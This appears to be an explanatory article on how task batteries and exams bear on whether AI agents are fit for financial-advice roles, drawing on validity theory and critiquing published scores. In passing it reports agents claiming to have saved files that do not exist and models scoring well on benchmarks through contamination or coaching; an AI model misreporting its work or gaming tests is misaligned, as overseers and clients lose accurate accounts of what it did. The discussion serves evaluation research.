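# Testing AI agents for professional roles such as financial advice: what task batteries show about fitness for deployment

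## The adviser's work, the assistant's work, and what "fit for deployment" means

An AI agent is a language model that completes tasks in steps, using tools such as search, files and messaging. To measure how well an agent does some kind of work, researchers and companies give it a task battery, a fixed set of tasks with scoring rules. People who build or buy agents often also want to judge from the score whether the agent is ready for a job in a profession such as law, medicine or finance.

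Financial advice is a good profession for examining that step. Most of the work is reading, calculating and writing, which language models can do, and the law regulates it closely because mistakes can cost people their savings. Many people also go without it. Only 9% of British consumers use traditional financial advice, according to *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a report on AI in retail finance for the board of the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the British regulator. About 26% trust general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT or Claude for financial advice.

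In this field, "advisory" covers at least four kinds of work. They differ in who relies on the output, who checks it and how much harm an error does, so an agent that does one well may still be a bad choice for another.

### Four roles

An office assistant gathers and checks client data so that an adviser can use it. In *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*, a master's dissertation at the University of Edinburgh, Milsom (2025) identified such assistants' tasks from industry reports and an interview with a product manager at Aveni, a company that makes AI for financial firms. The tasks included portfolio summaries, meeting schedules, filing and routine letters to clients. The adviser relies on this work and, at least in principle, also checks it, so most errors take only a few minutes to correct. An error that the adviser misses can do much more harm. If the assistant leaves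 a debt out of the file, the client looks better able to bear a loss than they are, and the adviser bases the recommendation on that mistake.

FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, does not require staff whose work is purely clerical to register (*1230. Associated Persons Exempt from Registration*). Accepting a customer's order does not count as clerical. If no registered colleague is available, an assistant may occasionally write down the details of an order, but a registered colleague must then confirm them with the customer before entering it. A software agent with access to a firm's trading system may need only one more permission to accept orders as well as note them.

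Analysts research companies and markets, and an agent can do this work well without learning anything about the person whose money is at stake. Portfolio managers and advisers rely on analysts' conclusions, which senior colleagues usually check. A wrong revenue figure can affect every client who holds the share, but more experts see it than see a client's file. Milsom describes a 2025 battery for this work, the Finance Agent Benchmark, in which agents answer 537 expert-written questions using web search and the US database of company filings.

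An adviser focuses on one particular client and tells them to buy, sell, hold or move something. The client generally knows less about the subject and relies on the recommendation. The firm's compliance staff may review the file, sometimes after the client has acted. Errors can take years to surface. For example, a client may find only at retirement that their pension was invested at far more risk than their finances could bear.

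General-purpose chatbots answer the public directly, so the user who relies on the answer is also the only person who can check it. Mills estimates that about 16% of UK adults, or roughly 9 million people, ask such tools financial questions. Debt-advice and consumer groups told the review about people who had first asked a chatbot and received wrong information, which human advisers then had to talk them out of. The FCA's published position is that these users are not receiving regulated advice. Fatchett (2026), in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?*, thinks this conclusion deserves serious scrutiny.

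### What a human adviser owes a client

British and American rules differ in wording and in whom they cover, but the main duties are similar. In Britain, many of them are in the FCA's *COBS 9A Suitability (MiFID and insurance-based investment products provisions)*. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) guide *Regulation Best Interest* (2019) explains the rule that American brokers follow. American investment advisers, a separate legal category, owe their clients a fiduciary duty, which the commission set out in the Federal Register (2019). *SEC Interpretation Offers Clarification on an Investment Adviser's Duties* (Williams and Lamb, 2019) explains that this duty has two components, care and loyalty.

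An adviser must first know the client. The British rules require a firm to learn about the client's knowledge and experience, their finances (including how much loss they could bear) and their aims (including how much risk they want to take). The firm must also take reasonable steps to make sure the information is reliable, for instance by looking for obvious inaccuracies. If it cannot get the necessary information, it must not make a recommendation. The American list of what a broker should consider is similar and adds items such as age, tax status and the need for ready cash.

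The advice must then fit what the adviser has learned. In British law this requirement is called suitability, and the American rule for brokers requires recommendations to be in the customer's best interest. Too many trades can breach either standard, even if each trade is reasonable alone. When a British firm advises a client to switch investments, it must be able to show that the benefits outweigh the costs. If nothing on offer is suitable, it must recommend nothing. That last duty matters for testing, because a battery cannot measure whether an agent knows when to withhold a recommendation if every task requires one.

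According to the American guide, the SEC judges a broker's care as of the time of the recommendation, without hindsight. Because a proper recommendation can lose money and a reckless one can make money, an agent's investment returns in a simulated market are weak evidence of the quality of its advice. The guide also says that a broker who has agreed to monitor an account and says nothing after a scheduled review has implicitly recommended that the customer hold. Tests of an agent that watches portfolios would therefore need to cover the occasions when it says nothing.

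Advisers must disclose conflicts of interest, such as payments from third parties or a preference for the firm's own products. They must also document their advice. A British firm gives an ordinary client a written suitability report, normally before the transaction, to explain how the recommendation fits the client's circumstances. The firm keeps the report, along with a record of the date, the time and the recommended product.

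British clients who get bad advice from an adviser can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, and the Financial Services Compensation Scheme can pay some claims when a firm has failed. PYMNTS's *Nobody Licensed AI to Give Financial Advice* (2026) points out that a licensed adviser also carries professional indemnity insurance and answers to a regulator, while a general-purpose chatbot comes with none of these protections. In the survey for the Mills review, only around two in five people correctly identified how much protection they would have when using such a tool for financial advice.

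Automation does not shift these duties. A British firm that advises partly or wholly through an automated system remains responsible for the suitability assessment, whatever score the system's developer has published.

### The parts of a task battery

One of Milsom's tasks, the Net Worth Snapshot, is small enough to show how a battery works. The agent has to find a client's assets and liabilities in a shared file store and work out the client's net worth. Suppose the client has a house worth £310,000, a pension of £142,000 and savings of £18,500, and owes £96,000 on a mortgage and £7,200 on a car. The right answer is £367,300, which the agent must save as a single line, in a set format, in a file called net_worth_snapshot.txt in the client's folder.

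The harness is the software that gives the model its tools, instructions and limits during the test. Milsom used OpenHands, an open-source harness that lets a model browse, run code and handle files. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, explains that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and the harness together. The choice of harness therefore affects the result.

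Scoring goes by checkpoints, each of which is one condition that a grader can check. The snapshot has three:

- The agent read the client's assets and liabilities (one point).
- The total is correct (one point).
- The right file is in the right place, in the right format (two points).

After the agent has finished, a short program grades the work by recomputing the total from the same inputs and checking that the file is in the folder. It does not rely on the agent's own report, because an agent may say it has saved the file when the folder is empty. The task counts as resolved only if all the checkpoints pass. Half of the points here depend on delivery, and the grader rejects any extra text, so an agent that gets £367,300 right but adds a polite sentence underneath has not resolved the task. That rule is sensible if another program will read the file, but an adviser who opened it would hardly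 notice the extra sentence.

Exact checks like these stop working when a task has many acceptable answers. If the agent must instead write the client a note explaining their net worth, the grader needs a rubric, which is a list of points, often weighted, for marking the note. The rubric might give three points for the correct figure and two for explaining that most of the money is in the house and the pension, and deduct five if the note recommends a product. Either a human expert or a model judge (a language model that grades another model's output) can apply the rubric. Milsom used a model judge only for chat messages, asking it a yes-or-no question about the conversation, and used ordinary code for the other checks. Model judges can grade large numbers of open-ended answers, but their verdicts vary between runs, and Anthropic advises calibrating them against human graders.

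Milsom chose the assistant's role over the adviser's partly because an assistant's output usually has a right answer that a program can verify, whereas investment judgement would need a panel of experts for every run. This makes the scores more dependable but limits what they measure. The client with £367,300 has only £18,500 in savings. Whether they could bear a loss on an investment depends on their income, commitments and plans, and even a perfect snapshot contains none of these.

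### Fitness for deployment as a claim with five parts

An agent is fit for deployment if a particular system, in a particular role, with a given client population and form of supervision, will do the work well enough and cause harm at no more than a tolerable rate. Changing the system, role, clients, supervision or tolerable rate of harm can change whether the agent is fit, even if its score on the task battery stays the same.

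An imaginary agent resolves 95 of 100 snapshot tasks and gets the total wrong in the other five. A firm runs it on 1,000 clients and, if the test was representative, gets about 50 wrong totals. The number that go undetected depends on supervision. If an adviser reviews every snapshot and catches four errors in five, 10 go undetected. If the adviser reviews only one snapshot in ten and catches the same share of the errors in those, 46 do. In general, the number is N × e × (1 − r × c), where N is the number of cases, e the agent's error rate, r the share of cases reviewed and c the share of errors the reviewer catches in them. The battery provides an estimate of e but no information about r or c. The value of c can also change, and Mills warns that oversight weakens when reviewers are overloaded, lack the right information or trust the output too readily. A more accurate agent could plausibly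 lower c, since a reviewer who rarely finds mistakes has less reason to look hard for them.

The same review describes supervision as a scale of five human roles. An operator uses the AI as a tool, and a collaborator plans and acts with it. A consultant gives guidance while the AI compares options and prepares decisions. An approver authorises the key steps the AI has prepared, and an observer watches while the AI acts within limits set in advance. A 5% error rate might be acceptable if an operator reads everything the agent produces, but not if the firm wants only observers.

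The agent's role determines who acts on its errors. When the agent works as an assistant, a wrong total goes to someone with training and a reason to doubt it. If the firm puts the same agent on its website, the total goes to a client, who may decide based on it that they can afford to retire. If the firm lets the agent recommend investments, the score has little bearing on the main risk, because none of the 100 tasks involved a recommendation.

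Client populations matter because errors are seldom spread evenly. Suppose nine in ten clients in the battery have simple finances and the rest own businesses, family trusts or property abroad. An overall error rate of 5% could then mean 1% among the simple cases and 41% among the complicated ones, and a firm that serves mostly business owners would have a rate close to 41%. The British rules anticipate something like this by requiring that the tools a firm uses to assess suitability be appropriately designed for use with its own clients. With a public chatbot, the users' habits matter as well as their finances. Mills puts 7% of British adults in a group that has little confidence in using AI but tends to trust its output, and these people would presumably catch fewer errors than most.

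The system can change after the test. The firm may switch to a cheaper model or connect the agent to a messier client database, and the supplier may update the model. The published score is still 95, but it describes a combination of model and harness that the firm no longer runs. Even an unchanged model can do worse over time, as financial products and customers' behaviour change in ways the test didn't cover.

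Somebody still has to choose the tolerable rate of harm. Ten wrong totals in 1,000 may be fine in notes for a meeting where the client will go over the figures anyway, but far too many if each one feeds into a pension transfer that the client cannot undo. Mills expects firms to automate most where tasks are routine and easy to reverse, and to keep stronger controls where an action is high in value or affects a customer's outcome. The choice also depends on what the agent is compared with. A firm whose human assistants get 30 totals in 1,000 wrong has some reason to accept an agent that lets 10 through. There is less agreement on the right comparison for chatbots, so two people could agree on all of a chatbot's scores and still disagree about whether to deploy it. A supporter can ask whether it leaves the large majority of people who take no professional advice better off than they would otherwise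 be. A critic can compare it with a licensed adviser, whose client has a file, a regulator and somewhere to complain.

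## How a test score supports a claim about a job

People can agree on a chatbot's score and still be wrong about what it means. Psychologists faced this problem decades before language models existed, because schools and employers were using tests to make decisions about people. Most of the concepts that researchers now apply to agents come from their work.

### What makes a test valid

Cronbach and Meehl (1955), in *Construct Validity in Psychological Tests*, distinguished several ways to validate a test, depending on what the tester wants to learn. If an employer gives applicants a block puzzle, the score is useful only if it predicts something else, such as factory output. That real-world result is the criterion. With a work sample, the employer may want exactly the behaviour the test calls for, so the main question is whether the tasks are a fair sample of the job. Sometimes a tester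 wants to measure a quality, such as anxiety, that has no agreed criterion or complete list of tasks. Such a quality is a construct, and construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the construct it is supposed to measure.

A battery of 100 tasks in which an agent prepares net worth snapshots from files is a work sample. If the battery's developer claims only that an agent can prepare snapshots from similar files, the tasks themselves provide most of the evidence. A developer who presents the same score as a measure of financial reasoning, or of readiness for wealth management, is making a claim about a construct, a broader quality that the tasks don't measure directly, and needs more evidence to support it.

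Cronbach and Meehl argue that a construct gets its meaning from a network of statements that connect it to other constructs and to things people can observe. Suppose the construct is judgement about suitability. An agent that has it should ask about debts before recommending an investment, and should recommend less risk when a client's capacity for loss falls. It should not change its recommendation when only the client's first name changes. Any of these predictions can fail, and if they keep failing, the developer has to give up the claim. The people who use a construct also need to roughly agree on its network. If one firm defines good advice as advice that a regulator would not fault, and another defines it as advice that leaves clients richer, evidence that satisfies the first may not satisfy the second.

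Two of the checks in the 1955 paper transfer easily to agents. The first is to watch how people arrive at their answers. If students fail a mathematics test mainly because they misread the questions, their low scores mostly reflect reading rather than mathematics. With an agent, evaluators can read the log of its steps. The second check is whether coaching that raises test scores also improves schoolwork. If it doesn't, the test is a poor measure. A developer who trains a model on tasks that resemble a battery is coaching it, so a higher score needs to be supported by better work outside the battery.

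Messick (1995) argued in *Validity of Psychological Assessment* that validity is a property of how people interpret and act on a score, not of the test itself. The two main threats he named are under-representation, where the test is too narrow and misses important parts of the construct, and irrelevant variance, where something other than the construct affects scores. Irrelevant variance can make a test too hard, as when a history exam penalises slow readers, or too easy, as when a question contains a clue to its answer.

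The snapshot task could have all of these problems. It omits most of what an assistant does. An agent fails if it adds a polite sentence, even though that has nothing to do with net worth. An agent might also pass by copying last year's snapshot, if it is still in the folder and the client's finances have hardly changed.

Whether a difficulty is irrelevant depends on the claim the score is meant to support. An extra sentence in the agent's output file should count as a failure if the firm's software will read the file, but not if the firm only wants to know whether the agent understands assets and liabilities. The effect of an irrelevant difficulty on scores can sometimes be measured. By Cronbach and Meehl's reasoning, if scores on the battery correlated 0.4 with scores on a pure test of file formatting, at least 16% (0.4 squared) of the reliable variation in the battery's scores would have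 nothing to do with finance.

These threats remain even when tasks are realistic. Messick warned that simulations of real work need particular care, because a detailed setting also contains clues. If every file in a simulated office is relevant to some task, an agent never has to work out which of 4,000 old documents matter.

### Four kinds of evidence, with financial examples

Content validity depends on how well the battery covers the job. To check it, a firm could list everything its assistants did in the past quarter and compare the list with the battery. If assistants spent a third of their time chasing pension providers for missing documents, and no task involves a missing document, the battery has a gap, even if its other tasks are well written.

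Tests of the same thing should also agree with each other, a property called convergent validity. For example, one test of judgement about suitability might have agents write recommendations for invented clients, and another might have them find faults in recommendations someone else wrote. Agents that do well on the first should tend to do well on the second. If they don't, at least one test is measuring something else, although the correlation alone doesn't show which.

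Discriminant validity requires scores to correlate less when tests measure different things than when they measure the same thing. Scores on the recommendation test should correlate more strongly with scores on the fault-finding test than with scores on a medieval history quiz. If all three correlate equally, the recommendation test may only show which models do better at everything, and its developer has no grounds for describing the result as skill in financial advice.

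To test predictive validity, a firm scores the agents before deployment and, six months after deployment, compares the scores with the number of errors that compliance staff found in the client files. This is the most direct evidence for a claim about a job, but also the slowest and most expensive to collect.

### From an agent's answers to a decision to deploy

Theorists had given plenty of advice on how to collect each kind of evidence, but Kane (1990), in *An Argument-based Approach to Validation*, complained that they offered little on which kinds to collect. Test developers could therefore choose whatever was convenient. He compared the situation to travelling fast while lost.

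His remedy was to write down the whole argument from the score to the conclusion, including its assumptions, and then to gather evidence on the assumptions that look weakest. *A contemporary approach to validity arguments* (Cook, Brydges and colleagues, 2015) explains the later form, which has four steps: scoring, generalisation, extrapolation and implications. *Validation of educational assessments* (Cook and Hatala, 2016) lists examples of the evidence needed for these steps. Both works are about testing health professionals, but the steps apply just as well to the imaginary agent that resolved 95 of 100 snapshot tasks.

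**Scoring** turns what the agent did into a number. This assumes that the grader passes good work and fails bad work. For human raters, the evidence includes how the testers chose and trained them. For a program or a model judge, someone can regrade a sample of the work by hand, including work that passed. Suppose a reviewer rereads the 95 passes and finds three clients with a loan that appears only in an email. Both the agent and the person who wrote the answer key missed these loans, so the agent actually got 92 right. Rerunning the same grader would not have revealed the errors.

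**Generalisation** is the inference from performance on these 100 tasks to performance on all tasks of the same kind. It requires enough tasks, a sensible plan for choosing them, and consistent grading. If the 100 tasks were a random sample, a score of 95 would be compatible with a true success rate from about 89% to 98%. A firm with 1,000 clients should then expect between 20 and 110 wrong totals, rather than exactly 50.

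The uncertainty grows if the tasks resemble one another. If the battery has only ten invented clients with ten tasks each, and results for the same client have a correlation of 0.3, the standard formula for clustered samples divides the number of tasks by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.3, which is 3.7. The 100 tasks then carry about as much information as 27 independent ones. A developer who doubles the battery by writing more questions about the same ten clients therefore learns much less than 200 independent tasks would show.

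**Extrapolation** is the inference from performance in the test to performance in the role. The evidence for it concerns how closely the test resembles the work and whether scores correspond to results outside the test. An agent could be right on 99% of all possible snapshot tasks and still do badly at a firm whose clients send photographs of statements, forget about old pensions and describe a loan from a parent as savings. A public chatbot's performance also depends on its users, and people who put their own questions to a model can get much worse results than the model gets alone.

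The inference from test performance to job performance is usually the weakest step, and more testing of the same sort doesn't strengthen it. A battery of 10,000 client snapshots would show almost conclusively how well an agent handles similar snapshots, but it wouldn't show how the agent handles a client who forgets about their pension.

**Implications** are the decisions people make based on the score. A firm that knows its agent's exact error rate in live work still has to decide what rate of harm to tolerate and how to supervise the agent. It needs evidence about consequences: how many errors reach clients, what they cost, how much time the agent saves, and whether advisers stop checking its work. In *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (2013), Kane argued that validating what a score means does not validate a use of it. Bad consequences can make a use unacceptable,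 but a firm that rightly refuses to let an agent advise clients has not shown that the agent's score was wrong.

Most of the evidence a developer can produce alone supports the first two steps of the argument. A developer can audit its grader and write more tasks, but it doesn't have the firm's clients, files or reviewers. Published scores therefore tend to have good support for the early steps and very little for the later ones.

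### How well work samples predict the performance of people

For human applicants, psychologists have measured the third step directly. They give people a work-sample test, later collect ratings of their job performance, usually from supervisors, and calculate the correlation between the scores and the ratings. A correlation of 0 means the test doesn't help predict the ratings, and 1 means it predicts them perfectly.

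*The Validity and Utility of Selection Methods in Personnel Psychology* (Schmidt and Hunter, 1998) summarised 85 years of research and ranked work samples first among selection methods, with a validity estimate of 0.54. That was the standard figure for many years. *Revisiting Meta-Analytic Estimates of Validity in Personnel Selection* (Sackett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) lowered it to 0.33, which is below the estimate of 0.42 for structured interviews.

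Part of the disagreement is about a statistical correction. A firm can rate only the people it hired. If it hired those with high scores, their scores are bunched together, and the correlation between scores and ratings is weaker than it would be among all applicants. Researchers raise the estimate to adjust for this. Sackett and colleagues argued that earlier work had often raised estimates too far, particularly in studies of existing employees, where the bunching was probably slight. They also used newer collections of studies.

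If scores and ratings both follow a bell curve, a correlation of 0.54 means that about 68 of every 100 people in the top half on the test will also be in the top half on the job. At 0.33 the number is 61, compared with 50 for a coin toss. So even for people, a test made of real pieces of the job gives an employer a modest advantage and leaves much of the variation in job performance unexplained.

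Some of the unexplained variation may come from errors in the ratings. Cronbach and Meehl pointed out that a criterion is sometimes no more valid than the test. A supervisor may rate a pleasant colleague too highly, and a client may rate an adviser on confidence and recent market returns. Validating an agent against client satisfaction would have the same problem.

Nobody appears to have published a comparable study of agents, one that scores many agents on a battery and compares the scores with their results in live professional work. Such a study would be hard to do because no responsible firm would give real clients to the agents with low scores, and the scores of the rest would bunch together, as those of successful applicants do. Suppliers also replace models within months, long before many errors in advice come to light. A small number of agents would also make the estimate imprecise.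 With 30 agents, an observed correlation of 0.33 would be compatible with a true value anywhere from roughly zero to 0.6.

A firm could avoid the first difficulty by having agents draft work on real cases, keeping the drafts from clients, and having reviewers who do not know the agents' test scores count the errors. It could also study one agent instead of comparing several, and check whether the agent fails the same kinds of task on real files as in the battery. The result would be less general, but it may be more useful to a firm that has already chosen its agent.

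### How often benchmarks come with evidence of validity

A benchmark is a public test with fixed questions and scoring, which developers use to compare models. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) examined how well researchers who create language model benchmarks support the claims they base on them.

They began with 46,114 articles published between 2018 and 2024 at six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing. A keyword search reduced these to 2,189, and the language model GPT-4o mini cut them to 522 by removing articles that were clearly off the subject. Then 29 expert reviewers selected 445 that introduced a new benchmark or substantially changed an old one, and answered a fixed set of questions about each. Some of the main results follow.

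| What the benchmark's authors did | Share of the 445 |
|---|---|
| Defined what they wanted to measure | 78.2% |
| Used complete real-world tasks | under 10% |
| Used at least some artificial tasks | 40.7% |
| Chose at least some tasks at random from a defined set | 17.1% |
| Scored at least partly by exact match with a set answer | 81.3% |
| Gave evidence of construct validity | 53.4% |
| Compared results with a human baseline | 32.4% |
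| Compared the benchmark with a more realistic setting | 31.2% |
| Used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests | 16.0% |

These figures depend on reviewers' judgement, and for most articles a single reviewer supplied the answers. Two reviewers read each of 46 articles, and their average agreement was 0.524 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes-or-no question, that would mean giving the same answer about 76% of the time. Any row could therefore be off by a few points, but errors of that size could not turn 16% into a majority.

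The 53.4% figure probably overstates how well benchmarks are validated. Bean and colleagues counted an article if it offered any evidence of validity. One of their examples is a suggestion that the benchmark's design captured users' intentions better, which is much weaker evidence than a comparison with live work. Their example of a complete real-world task, writing a correct database query from a question in plain English, is also much smaller than handling a client file.

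The reviewers also show how a claim can go beyond what a valid test measures. They judge GSM8K, a widely used set of school arithmetic problems, generally valid for measuring performance on such problems. However, models did noticeably worse on a fresh set of similar questions, which suggests that some had seen the originals in training. The reviewers also wanted a clearer account of how an arithmetic test supports claims about logical reasoning in general. The same difficulty arises when the developer of a battery of client snapshots uses its results to make claims about financial advice.

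The review stops in 2024 and does not cover benchmarks that companies released without peer review or those published in specialist journals. It therefore misses many batteries for professional work. Recent batteries tend to use more realistic tasks, so the figure of under 10% may not describe them well. There is less reason to think that they have escaped the other weaknesses, since a test can use realistic tasks and still lack error bars or a comparison with live work.

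### Why a score may mean less for a model than for a person

A firm that hires someone based on a test relies on much more than the test. *Educational Measurement* (2026) notes, for example, that doctors must meet education and training requirements as well as pass exams before a medical board will license them. Employers also know a lot about which skills tend to go together in people. Someone who can reconcile three pension statements can usually tell when a client has misunderstood a question, even if no test covered that skill. The test can leave out a large part of the job because anyone who passes is likely to have the other skills the job requires.

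Nobody has that kind of background knowledge about a model. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Oxford, describes several reasons for caution. A model may have seen the test questions during training. Rewording a question, or changing the names in an arithmetic problem, can sharply change the model's results, which would be odd in a person who understood the problem. Even the idea of a population of models is doubtful, because companies may release only those that do well in internal tests, and the models in use change much faster than human abilities do.

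The skills of models are related. Kearns compared the scores of 4,395 models on 19 sets of puzzles and found that a model that beat the others on one set tended to beat them on the rest. The average correlation between sets was 0.64, but individual correlations varied widely. Two tasks that both involved recalling details from lists had a correlation of 0.93, while judging statements about sport and working out who was lying had a correlation of only 0.11.

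However, correlation shows how agents compare with one another, while fitness for deployment depends on how well each one performs. Imagine five agents that resolve 80, 85, 90, 93 and 95% of snapshot tasks, and that notice a missing debt in 10, 14, 19, 22 and 25% of cases. The correlation is above 0.99, and the snapshot score correctly identifies the best agent, but that agent still overlooks three missing debts in four. An employer can roughly predict how careful a human assistant will be if they get 95% of totals right, but the only way to find out how often an agent notices missing debts is to test for them.

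### Measuring construct validity with factor models

Convergent and discriminant validity are both about patterns of correlation, so with enough models and enough tests it should be possible to measure them. The usual tool is the latent factor model, which psychologists developed to study human abilities. In its simplest form it is

x = Lf + e

where x is a list of one model's scores on all the tests, f is a shorter list of its unobserved abilities, and e is error. L is a table of weights, or loadings, that give the strength of the connection between each test and each ability. A statistical program estimates the weights from the scores of many models. If two tests both measure judgement about suitability, they should have large weights on the same ability (convergent validity), and a history quiz should have a smaller weight on it (discriminant validity). The error term leaves room for quirks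 of a particular test, such as an awkward answer format.

Earlier researchers who applied factor analysis to language models kept finding one dominant factor behind nearly all the test scores. Ilić and Gignac (2024) called theirs "Artificial General Ability", after the general factor in research on human intelligence. Kearns suspected that this factor largely reflected a model's size, measured by its number of parameters, or adjustable values. Larger models tend to do better at most things, and people have no equivalent of a parameter count. Researchers who ignore size in a factor analysis might therefore mistake it for an ability.

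To test this, Kearns used public results from the OpenLLM Leaderboard for the 4,395 models, all open, with between under 1 billion and over 140 billion parameters. The 19 sets of puzzles came from a benchmark called BIG-Bench Hard. An ordinary factor model again produced a dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation the tests shared. Model size explained about 47% of the differences between models on this factor. Kearns then fitted what he calls a structured capabilities model, in which size influences the abilities and scores rise along an S-shaped curve, slowly at first, then quickly, then slowly again as they approach 100%.

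In this version, no single factor dominated any longer. The three largest factors accounted for 41, 36 and 14% of the shared variation, and they made some sense as abilities. The first was associated with simple counting and parsing, the second with tasks such as detecting sarcasm or judging everyday causes, and the third with keeping track of objects and events over several steps. Adding size also improved the two measures of fit that penalise complexity.

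Kearns's results only partly support his conclusion that the general factor is best explained as a stand-in for size. A version of the model with the S-shaped curve but no information about size divided the variation almost identically, into 41, 37 and 14%, so the curve, rather than size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. That version also fit better on the measures that ignore complexity. If size explains 47% of the differences on the original factor, more than half have some other source. Training data and methods are obvious candidates, and a single number for size would not capture either.

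He also tested whether the estimated abilities could predict results on a task left out of the model. He set aside one set of puzzles at a time, used the lowest-scoring 80% of language models to learn how scores on it related to the abilities, and predicted the scores of the top 20%. His method beat the main existing alternative on 12 of the 19 sets, with an average squared error of 1.156 against 1.473. Predictions from model size alone were far worse, with an error of 3.561. But the difference between the two leading methods was not statistically significant (p = 0.637), and about 70% of it came from one set of puzzles about the order of events.

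For someone assessing a finance battery, the most useful part of this work is a way to test a developer's claim. Given scores from enough models on several financial and non-financial tests, a researcher could check whether the financial tests measure anything in common beyond general ability. The 19 sets of puzzles cannot be used for this check because they are all multiple choice and none resembles a client file. Kearns himself says that they do not adequately represent real-world work. He also uses test scores to predict only other test scores, not performance in a job. To predict job performance, researchers would need to add results from live work to the table of scores, such as the error rate that reviewers found in each agent's client files.

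## Licensing exams and question tests

An exam is the easiest professional test to give a model, because experts have already agreed on the syllabus, the answers and the pass mark. Most readers also know that people study for months to reach that mark. But the professions rarely treat a pass as enough to practise.

### What a professional exam is for

The Certified Financial Planner (CFP) certificate is an American credential for people who advise households. A private organisation, CFP Board, awards it. CFP Board's *For Students* lists four requirements:

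- approved coursework and a bachelor's degree
- a pass in a six-hour multiple-choice exam
- 6,000 hours of relevant professional experience, or a 4,000-hour apprenticeship spent working with clients under a CFP professional's direct supervision
- a signed ethics declaration and a background check

The CFP exam tests knowledge. CFP Board's *About the Exam* explains that the exam's questions draw on research into the tasks planners perform and what they need to know to perform them, so the exam has better evidence of content validity than most benchmarks. A model that passes has met only one of the four certification requirements. Another is about three years of full-time experience, which CFP Board says prepares people to plan for the public without supervision. The exam does not have to test whether a candidate can get an embarrassed client to mention a debt, because candidates can learn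 that during those years.

The exam also sets a minimum standard, which 66% of the 3,621 candidates met in July 2026, according to CFP Board's *The Financial Planning Profession's Momentum Continues with Another Record CFP® Exam* (2026). CFP Board's *CFP® Exam* describes the result as pass or fail, so someone who barely passes gets the same result as someone who answers nearly everything correctly. A gap of a few points between two models that would both pass therefore has no official meaning.

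American law requires financial advisers to register but not to hold the CFP certificate, so a perfect score on the CFP exam would not give a person or a program permission to advise anyone. The SEC's *Investor Bulletin*, issued with FINRA and the association of state regulators, explains that private organisations grant such designations and that no regulator endorses them. Some kinds of registration involve a separate qualification exam, and registration also brings oversight and possible disciplinary action.

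### Origin's 98.3%

Origin, an American personal finance company, sells an AI adviser directly to consumers. When OpenAI announced its own personal finance benchmark, Origin replied with *ChatGPT Scored 82.5 on Its Own Personal Finance Benchmark*, which reported that Origin's adviser had scored 98.3% on 6,000 questions. On the same questions, OpenAI's 2025 model GPT-5 scored 93.8% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 93.1%.

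The difference between Origin's product and GPT-5 is too large to be luck. Out of 6,000 questions, Origin's product got about 102 wrong and GPT-5 about 372, while chance would typically change Origin's count by only about 10. The more serious doubts are about what the questions were and how Origin ran the test.

The article's title refers to the "actual" CFP exam, but its text describes "sample questions". Origin's engineering post, *How We Built the First AI Financial Advisor with Full-Context Reasoning*, calls them "CFP-style". CFP Board's *CFP® Exam Preparation* offers two full practice exams of 170 questions each, which would supply fewer than 6% of the 6,000 questions. CFP Board (2025) also launched a practice app with the company that administers the exam. Origin does not say who wrote its questions. If a training company or a language model wrote most of them, they may be easier than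 the real ones or contain clues to the answers, and CFP Board's validation of its exam would not apply to them.

Origin reports a headline average of 98.3% but also says that scores stayed between 95% and 97% across multiple runs. Both figures cannot describe the same runs. The range probably describes an older version of the product, since the engineering post says the score rose from 96%, and a help page, Origin's *How accurate is AI Advisor*, still gives an average of 96.4%. The help page also calls the testing independent, although Origin describes running the benchmark itself in the engineering post.

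It is also unclear whether the systems were tested on equal terms. Origin says that none had access to external tools or retrieval, yet it credits its improvement partly to live code execution, which lets the product calculate to the cent. Origin may not count its own code as an external tool, in which case its product had a calculator that the others lacked. But if no code ran during the test, code execution cannot explain the higher score. Origin also mentions expanded CFP training datasets, which are a form of coaching. It has not shown that the gain carries over to work outside the test, and it acknowledges in a disclaimer that results on standardised questions may not represent results for clients.

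Origin's one worked example does not support its case. A question mentioned restricted stock units (shares promised as pay) at a private company. The product asked whether the user was sure and suggested that they might have stock options instead. Origin presents this as the kind of inconsistency that generic models miss, but private American companies do grant restricted stock units, often with a condition that delays the shares until the company is sold or listed. The suggestion could lead a client to doubt a correct description of their own pay, which matters because options are taxed differently.

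Even with these faults, the test is informative about general-purpose models. Origin had no commercial reason to overstate GPT-5's accuracy, and the 93.8% result suggests that such models already know most of what American planners study for the exam. That is somewhat encouraging for a firm that wants an assistant to look up rules for a trained adviser.

### Which humans did the model beat?

Origin says that human CFP professionals average 79.5% but gives no source. CFP Board reports exam results as pass or fail, and its description of the scoring gives no average score. In the engineering post, Origin also compares its product with "top" human planners at about 85% and with a "pass-rate baseline" of about 75%. A pass rate is the share of candidates who pass, so it cannot be compared with the share of questions a model gets right. The exam's pass rate in July 2026 was 66%. Nothing indicates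 that any human answered the 6,000 questions.

An earlier case from law shows how much the comparison group matters. In March 2023 OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had scored in about the top 10% of test-takers on a simulation of the bar exam, which American law graduates must generally pass to practise. Its score was 298 out of 400, enough to pass in every state that used that version of the exam. In *Re-evaluating GPT-4's bar exam performance* (2024), Eric Martínez found that the 90th percentile appeared to come from a February sitting, when an unusually large share of candidates are retaking the exam after failing in July.

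Compared with July candidates, the same GPT-4 score was below the 69th percentile. Martínez estimated that it was at about the 62nd percentile among people taking the exam for the first time and about the 48th among those who passed. On the essays alone, GPT-4 was at about the 15th percentile of those who passed. He also questioned the essay marks because the grading departed from the official procedure.

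GPT-4 is now several generations old, so these percentiles don't measure current models, but the choice of comparison group still matters. The re-analysis upheld the claim that GPT-4 would have passed, but not the claim that it outperformed nine in ten candidates. A client choosing between a chatbot and a lawyer needs a comparison with people who passed, since only they can practise.

### Exams with written answers

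The weak essays suggest that models may have done well on exams mainly because they could choose answers from a list. The Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exams, which investment analysts and portfolio managers take, provide a way to check this, because the third of their three levels combines multiple-choice questions with written answers.

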